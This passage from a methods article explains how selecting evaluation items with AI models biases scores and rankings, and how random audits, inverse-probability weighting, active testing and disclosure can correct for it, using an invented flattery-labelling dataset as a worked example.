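Builders who filter questions can most directly reduce the penalty on each panel member by using a larger panel. A larger panel costs more to run, and in Li's tests it didn't reduce the part of the penalty that comes from a member's relatives. Spreading places on the panel across model lines did reduce the disadvantage of a line that had held half of them. In most cases, the lines that gained places lost between 0.05 and 0.26 points. Li did not test whether spreading the places gives a more accurate ranking. Phang and colleagues had already suggested filtering with a varied group of models, but warned that this would still favour questions on which annotators disagree.

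Another option is to report panel members separately from the other models, as the main ranking of Humanity's First Exam does. Readers then know which scores are likely to be too low, even if the size of the penalty is unknown. Li also recommends marking models from the same lines as panel members, and stating whether the scored answers are the ones used as votes.

Zheng and Yang (2026) chose questions using models from half of the developers and scored only models from the other half. No model could lose points because of its own role in choosing the questions, though a scored model might still be derived from one that helped choose them. This is harder to do when a few developers make most of the leading models. All 18 models in the main ranking of Humanity's First Exam come from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, whose older models filtered the questions, so excluding these developers' models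 would leave none to rank.

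## Random checks and weighting that correct for selection

Using more varied selectors or filter models can reduce the bias in a dataset, but it doesn't show how much bias is left. To measure that, people have to judge a random sample of the pairs the selector rejected. If every pair has a known, non-zero probability of reaching the raters, builders can divide each answer by that probability, and the resulting total will be correct on average.

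Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and its basic form is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Let y be 1 for a pair labelled "yes" and 0 for a pair labelled "no", and let π be the pair's inclusion probability. Then:

Estimated number of "yes" pairs = Σ y ÷ π, added up over the pairs that raters judged

A "yes" pair with an inclusion probability of 0.05 counts as 20 if raters see it and as 0 if they don't. Its average contribution is therefore 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is correct regardless of how good the selector is.

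A fixed top-five rule doesn't meet the condition, because the selected pairs have a selection probability of one and all the others have a probability of zero. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the estimated average then leaves out exactly what the ignored items would have contributed. In the version of the invented dataset where the selector misses 400 "yes" pairs, the estimate omits those 400, and no reweighting of the 5,000 judged pairs can restore them.

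Farquhar and colleagues propose making the choice partly random. Builders can follow the selector most of the time and pick an item completely at random the rest of the time. They can also convert the selector's scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring items are more likely to be chosen but every item has some chance. In an audit sample, a simple version of the same idea, raters judge everything the selector chose plus a random share of the rest.

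### An audit of 1,750 pairs

Suppose the builders draw 1,750 of the 35,000 unasked pairs at random, or 5%. They can expect to find about 20 of the 400 missed "yes" pairs. Each stands for 20, so the estimate is 400. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

35,000 × √(p × (1 − p) × 0.95 ÷ 1,750) ≈ 87, where p = 400 ÷ 35,000

Most audits of this size would therefore give an estimate between about 230 and 570, which corresponds to a selector recall between 74% and 87% and a prevalence between 4.6% and 5.4%. The range is wide, but it rules out the 100% recall and 4% prevalence that the dataset would show without an audit.

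Raters now judge 17% of all pairs instead of 12.5%. With the timings used earlier, mixing the audit questions into the ordinary lists adds roughly six hours to the 163 that three raters already need, because each conversation gets an average of 1.75 more questions at about four seconds each. If the builders run the audit later as a separate job, raters have to reread about 830 conversations, which takes nearly 90 hours.

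A faster separate audit would cover all 35 unasked questions for 50 conversations, much as ABCD-LINK searched whole documents for a sample of sentences. It would take about 11 hours. But missed "yes" pairs probably cluster in certain conversations, so the estimate would be less precise than one from 1,750 pairs scattered across conversations.

The audit can also correct comparisons between tested models. In the earlier example, two equally good models had measured F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.71 because one tended to miss the same pairs as the selector. Of the 20 missed pairs in the audit, the related model would find about four and the unrelated model about 16. Their corrected recall would be:

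- Related model: (1,520 + 4 × 20) ÷ (1,600 + 20 × 20) = 0.80
- Unrelated model: (1,280 + 16 × 20) ÷ (1,600 + 20 × 20) = 0.80

Precision also comes out at 0.80, because each model answered "yes" 2,000 times, which the builders can count without raters. The false advantage disappears on average, but any single audit will leave some error. The table shows how this error depends on audit size. The F1 column assumes that the two models find missed pairs independently.

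| Pairs audited | Missed "yes" pairs found | Standard error, number missed | Standard error, F1 gap | Extra seconds per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 4 | 198 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| 1,750 | 20 | 87 | 0.036 | 7 |
| 3,500 | 40 | 60 | 0.025 | 14 |
| 10,500 | 120 | 30 | 0.013 | 42 |

The published error correlations implied that related models gain between 0.004 and 0.025 in F1. An audit of 1,750 pairs is too small to detect gains of that size. Clearly distinguishing even a gain of 0.025 from chance would take about 10,500 pairs. With an audit that large, each rater would spend 237 seconds per conversation, still less than the 335 seconds for the full list.

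Builders who use failure selection can do something similar. If MMLU-Pro had kept a random tenth of the 5,886 questions its filter dropped and counted each one ten times, it could have reported both a score on the hard questions and an estimated score on all the candidates. Readers could then have seen how much the filter changed the ranking.

### Checking likely misses more often

An audit can divide the unasked pairs into groups by score and sample each group at a different rate, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose 5,000 pairs scored just below the cutoff and contain 300 of the missed "yes" pairs, while the other 30,000 scored very low and contain 100. The builders could judge 1,000 of the higher-scoring pairs, each with a weight of 5, and 750 of the low-scoring pairs, each with a weight of 40. This would find about 62 missed pairs instead of 20 and reduce the standard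 error from 87 to 71.

The gain depends on how well the selector's scores predict where the missed pairs are. If the near misses contained only 100 of the missed pairs and the low-scoring group 300, the same plan would have a standard error of about 109, which is worse than a simple random audit. The estimate would still be right on average, but each "yes" in the low-scoring group would raise it by 40. Builders often need an audit because they know little about what the selector misses, and unequal sampling is risky in that case.

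### Choosing test items by expected loss

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) extended unequal sampling to estimate one model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, from as few labelled test items as possible. They point out that labelling the items the model is least certain about will probably make the model look worse than it is, because those items tend to be harder than average.

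Their solution uses the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, which Farquhar and colleagues had developed. Raters label M items from a pool of N, and the builders draw the items one at a time without putting any back. If the item drawn at step m had a probability q of being drawn at that step, its weight is:

v = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × (1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

LURE's estimate is the average of v × loss over the labelled items, where v is an item's weight. Suppose the builders draw ten items from 100. The first item drawn gets a weight of about 0.27 if it had a 5% chance of being drawn, and about 4.6 if it had a 0.2% chance. When all remaining items are equally likely at every step, every weight is exactly 1 and LURE is an ordinary average. The formula is more complicated than Horvitz–Thompson weighting because the pool shrinks with each draw. LURE is called "levelled" because an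 item's expected weight doesn't depend on when it was drawn.

Ideally, builders would draw items with probability exactly proportional to their loss. A single item would then give the right answer, because loss divided by probability would be the same for every item. Builders don't know the losses in advance, so they use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict them. Kossen and colleagues suggest taking the surrogate from a different model family so that its errors differ from the tested model's. A poor surrogate does less harm here than a poor selector does under a top-five rule, because the weights keep the estimate unbiased and a poor surrogate only makes it less precise.

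In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to make the method practical for language models. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of retraining it after each new label. In their main tests, Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters classified movie reviews, financial news, hate speech and subjective sentences. Active testing reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, typically by 25% to 50% and sometimes by 80%. The team measured squared error, so random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to achieve the same 32% reduction.

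The smaller Llama worked well as a surrogate for the larger one. The method also worked when the surrogate chose items without any predictions from the tested model. This is useful for a shared dataset, which has to be used to test models that don't exist yet. The same weights give an unbiased estimate of any model's average loss, although the estimate may be noisy if the items were chosen for a different model.

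Active testing failed in one case, when the larger Llama was both the surrogate and the tested model on the movie reviews. Of the 45 reviews with the highest loss, 75% had wrong labels, and removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. A confident surrogate gives an apparently easy item a small chance of being drawn and therefore a large weight. If that item has a wrong label, a correct answer from the tested model is scored as a mistake, and the large weight magnifies the error.

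### Starting from the model's labels

The methods so far use a model only to decide what people label. Builders can also start from the model's own labels and use a sample of human ones to correct them. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call their version confidence-driven inference. To estimate an average, they calculate the following for each item and take the mean:

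λ × model label + (human label − λ × model label) × (1 ÷ π if a person labelled the item, otherwise 0)

Suppose the model wrongly labels a pair "yes" (1), the true label is "no" (0), the inclusion probability is 0.05 and λ is 1. If nobody checks the pair, it contributes 1. If a person checks it, it contributes 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19. The average contribution is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which matches the true label. λ determines how much the model's labels count, and the method uses the value that should give the smallest error. At λ = 0, the formula reduces to Horvitz–Thompson weighting. The same happens if the model's label for every unasked pair is "no", as in the invented dataset. Its builders would therefore gain nothing from this method unless they used the selector's scores instead of yes/no labels.

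The team asked GPT-4o how likely each of its answers was to be right, then trained a second program to predict GPT-4o's errors from these estimates. It gave items with larger predicted errors a higher chance of being checked by a person.

The table shows results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means that the 500 labels were as useful as 650 would have been without the model. Coverage is how often a confidence interval contains the correct value, and the target was 90%.

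| Estimated quantity | Gain, checks guided by confidence | Gain, random checks | Coverage, model labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on perceived politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on perceived politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and a headline's climate stance | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
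| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

GPT-4o agreed with people most often on the climate headlines, yet its labels alone gave a result in the wrong direction, so high agreement on individual labels doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. The comparison between random and selected checks is less clear. The version with random checks always used the model's labels at full strength (λ = 1), so some of the other version's advantage may come from adjusting λ rather than from choosing better items to check.

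Setting inclusion probabilities directly from a model's stated confidence can make the estimate noisier. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that the noise grows with the model's squared error times (1 ÷ π − 1), where π is an item's inclusion probability. If an overconfident model is wrong about an item with an inclusion probability of 0.001, and that item is selected, the human correction counts a thousand times.

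Their remedy is a compromise between the model's probabilities and equal ones. The version they recommend raises the model's probability to the power 1 − ρ and the equal probability to the power ρ, then multiplies the results. With ρ = 0.5 and an equal probability of 0.05, a model probability of 0.001 becomes about 0.007 before rescaling to fit the budget, so the weight falls from 1,000 to about 140. The method moves closer to equal probabilities when the error predictions look unreliable. In tests on survey, census and text data, it was essentially never worse than equal sampling or sampling by the model's uncertainty, and it was sometimes clearly better than both.

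*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines LURE with labels from a cheap model. Before weighting each item's loss, the method subtracts λ times the amount by which the loss implied by the cheap model's label exceeds the average of such losses over the whole pool. With the best λ, this multiplies LURE's variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ here is the correlation between LURE's estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the variance.

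They tested the method with 500 labels on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, but not on language models. It usually had a smaller error than both LURE and random sampling. On the image datasets, LURE alone did worse than random sampling, probably because its surrogate predicted the losses poorly. This is another reason to try a sampling plan on a small scale before relying on it.

A cheap model's labels may also be too inaccurate to help. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out what share of items people should label if the builders choose them at random. Let c be the cost of a model label divided by the cost of a human one, E the model's mean squared error and V the variance of the human labels. The best share is:

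√(c × E ÷ (V − E)), or 100% if E is at least V ÷ (1 + c)

If 5% of pairs are "yes" pairs, V is 0.0475. With a model that is wrong on 2% of pairs and costs a hundredth as much as a person, people would still label about 9% of the pairs. A model that is wrong on 5% of pairs doesn't help, because it is no more accurate than always answering "no".

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of sampling methods, tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, using labels from 18 models. The researchers chose items for human labelling at random, by lowest model confidence or with Gligorić and colleagues' method. This choice mattered little compared with how they used the human labels afterwards.

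With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of tests found a difference when none existed. Adding model labels without a correction raised this false positive rate to between 30% and 38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to the intended 5%, but correction methods missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall error rate on average, about 20%.

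This seems to conflict with the gains Gligorić and colleagues report. Their guarantee applies to large samples and compares the method only with human labels sampled with the same probabilities. Such a sample may be worse than a simple random one. They also measured the precision of five estimates, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted right and wrong conclusions across many tasks. A random audit is the safer default for a dataset builder, and guided sampling is worth adding once a pilot shows that the model's scores predict its errors.

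### Errors that weighting leaves in place

After an audit of 1,750 pairs, the builders know that the selector missed about 400 "yes" pairs, but they can identify only about 20 of them. The other 380 or so remain unlabelled or wrongly marked "no". Weighting can correct the estimated prevalence and the models' average scores, but users still can't tell whether a particular unasked conversation contains flattery. Weighting also doesn't help someone who trains a model on the individual labels.

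Estimates for single questions are much less certain than the total. With 40 questions, the audit covers about 44 pairs per question and finds, on average, one missed "yes" for every two questions. If the selector missed 60 of the 100 conversations with flattery, the audit would find about three of them, and the estimate of 60 would have a standard error of about 34. Even if the audit found none for a question, the selector could have missed more than 50. Builders who care about particular questions should audit those more heavily.

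Raters' mistakes also matter more in an audit, because the builders multiply them too. If raters wrongly answer "yes" to 1% of the audited "no" pairs, they add about 17 false positives to the 20 real ones, and the estimate rises from 400 to nearly 750. An expert could quickly recheck all 37 "yes" answers, which would remove the false positives but not reveal any "yes" pairs the raters had missed.

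Weighting also does not correct for anchoring. Unless the builders hide which pairs the selector rejected, raters may lean towards "no" on the audited ones, and the weighted total will then underestimate the number of misses.

### Sampling by rater group

The answer to a subjective question can depend on who is asked. Dataset builders who report separate results for groups of raters have to decide how often to ask each group, as well as which items to show. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) extends confidence-driven inference to this problem. The method predicts a model's error from a rater's age, gender and education, collects more answers from the groups whose views the model predicts badly, and uses weights to correct for the unequal sampling.

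They tested it on ratings of how polite emails were and how offensive online comments were, using labels from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was least accurate for raters aged 50 and over. The table shows the average error in percentage points over 20 trials.

| Ratings | Raters | Random sampling | Sampling by predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Aged 50 and over | 13.63 | 11.23 |
| Politeness | Average of three age groups | 6.35 | 7.10 |
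| Offensiveness | Aged 50 and over | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Offensiveness | Average of three age groups | 3.86 | 6.04 |

The method helped the group it was meant to help but increased the average error across groups, especially for offensiveness. The gains also rest on very few answers. In the politeness task, the number of answers from raters aged 50 and over rose from about 9 to 12. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to improve results for particular groups, not for everyone. Dataset builders who already know which groups they want to report on could instead set a minimum number of raters for each.

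### What to disclose

Users can apply these corrections only if the builders publish how they chose the pairs. The table lists what builders should disclose, with entries for the invented dataset.

| Information | Entry for the invented dataset |
|---|---|
| Selector | The model's name and exact version |
| Prompt | The full instruction and the wording of all 40 questions |
| Threshold or other cutoff | The five highest-scoring questions per conversation |
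| Inclusion probabilities | 1 for the 5,000 selected pairs and 0.05 for the rest, stored with each pair |
| Unasked pairs | 33,250 left blank, not recorded as "no" |
| Audit results | 1,750 judged, 20 "yes"; an estimated 400 missed, with a standard error of 87; counts for each question |
| Related models | Ranked models that share the selector's developer or base model, or that trained on its outputs |

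The inclusion probabilities are especially useful to people who test new models later. These testers can run a model on all 40,000 pairs, compare its answers with the 6,750 human labels and apply the weights without hiring any raters. Marking related models, as Li advised for filter panels, helps them see which scores to treat most cautiously if the audit is small.

Builders should also list the selectors and prompts they tried and rejected. Baumann and colleagues recommend this for research that uses model labels, because they could produce a false positive in 94% of the cases where no difference existed, just by choosing among their models and prompts. Builders who try several selectors and publish only one could favour a particular model in the same way, even by accident.
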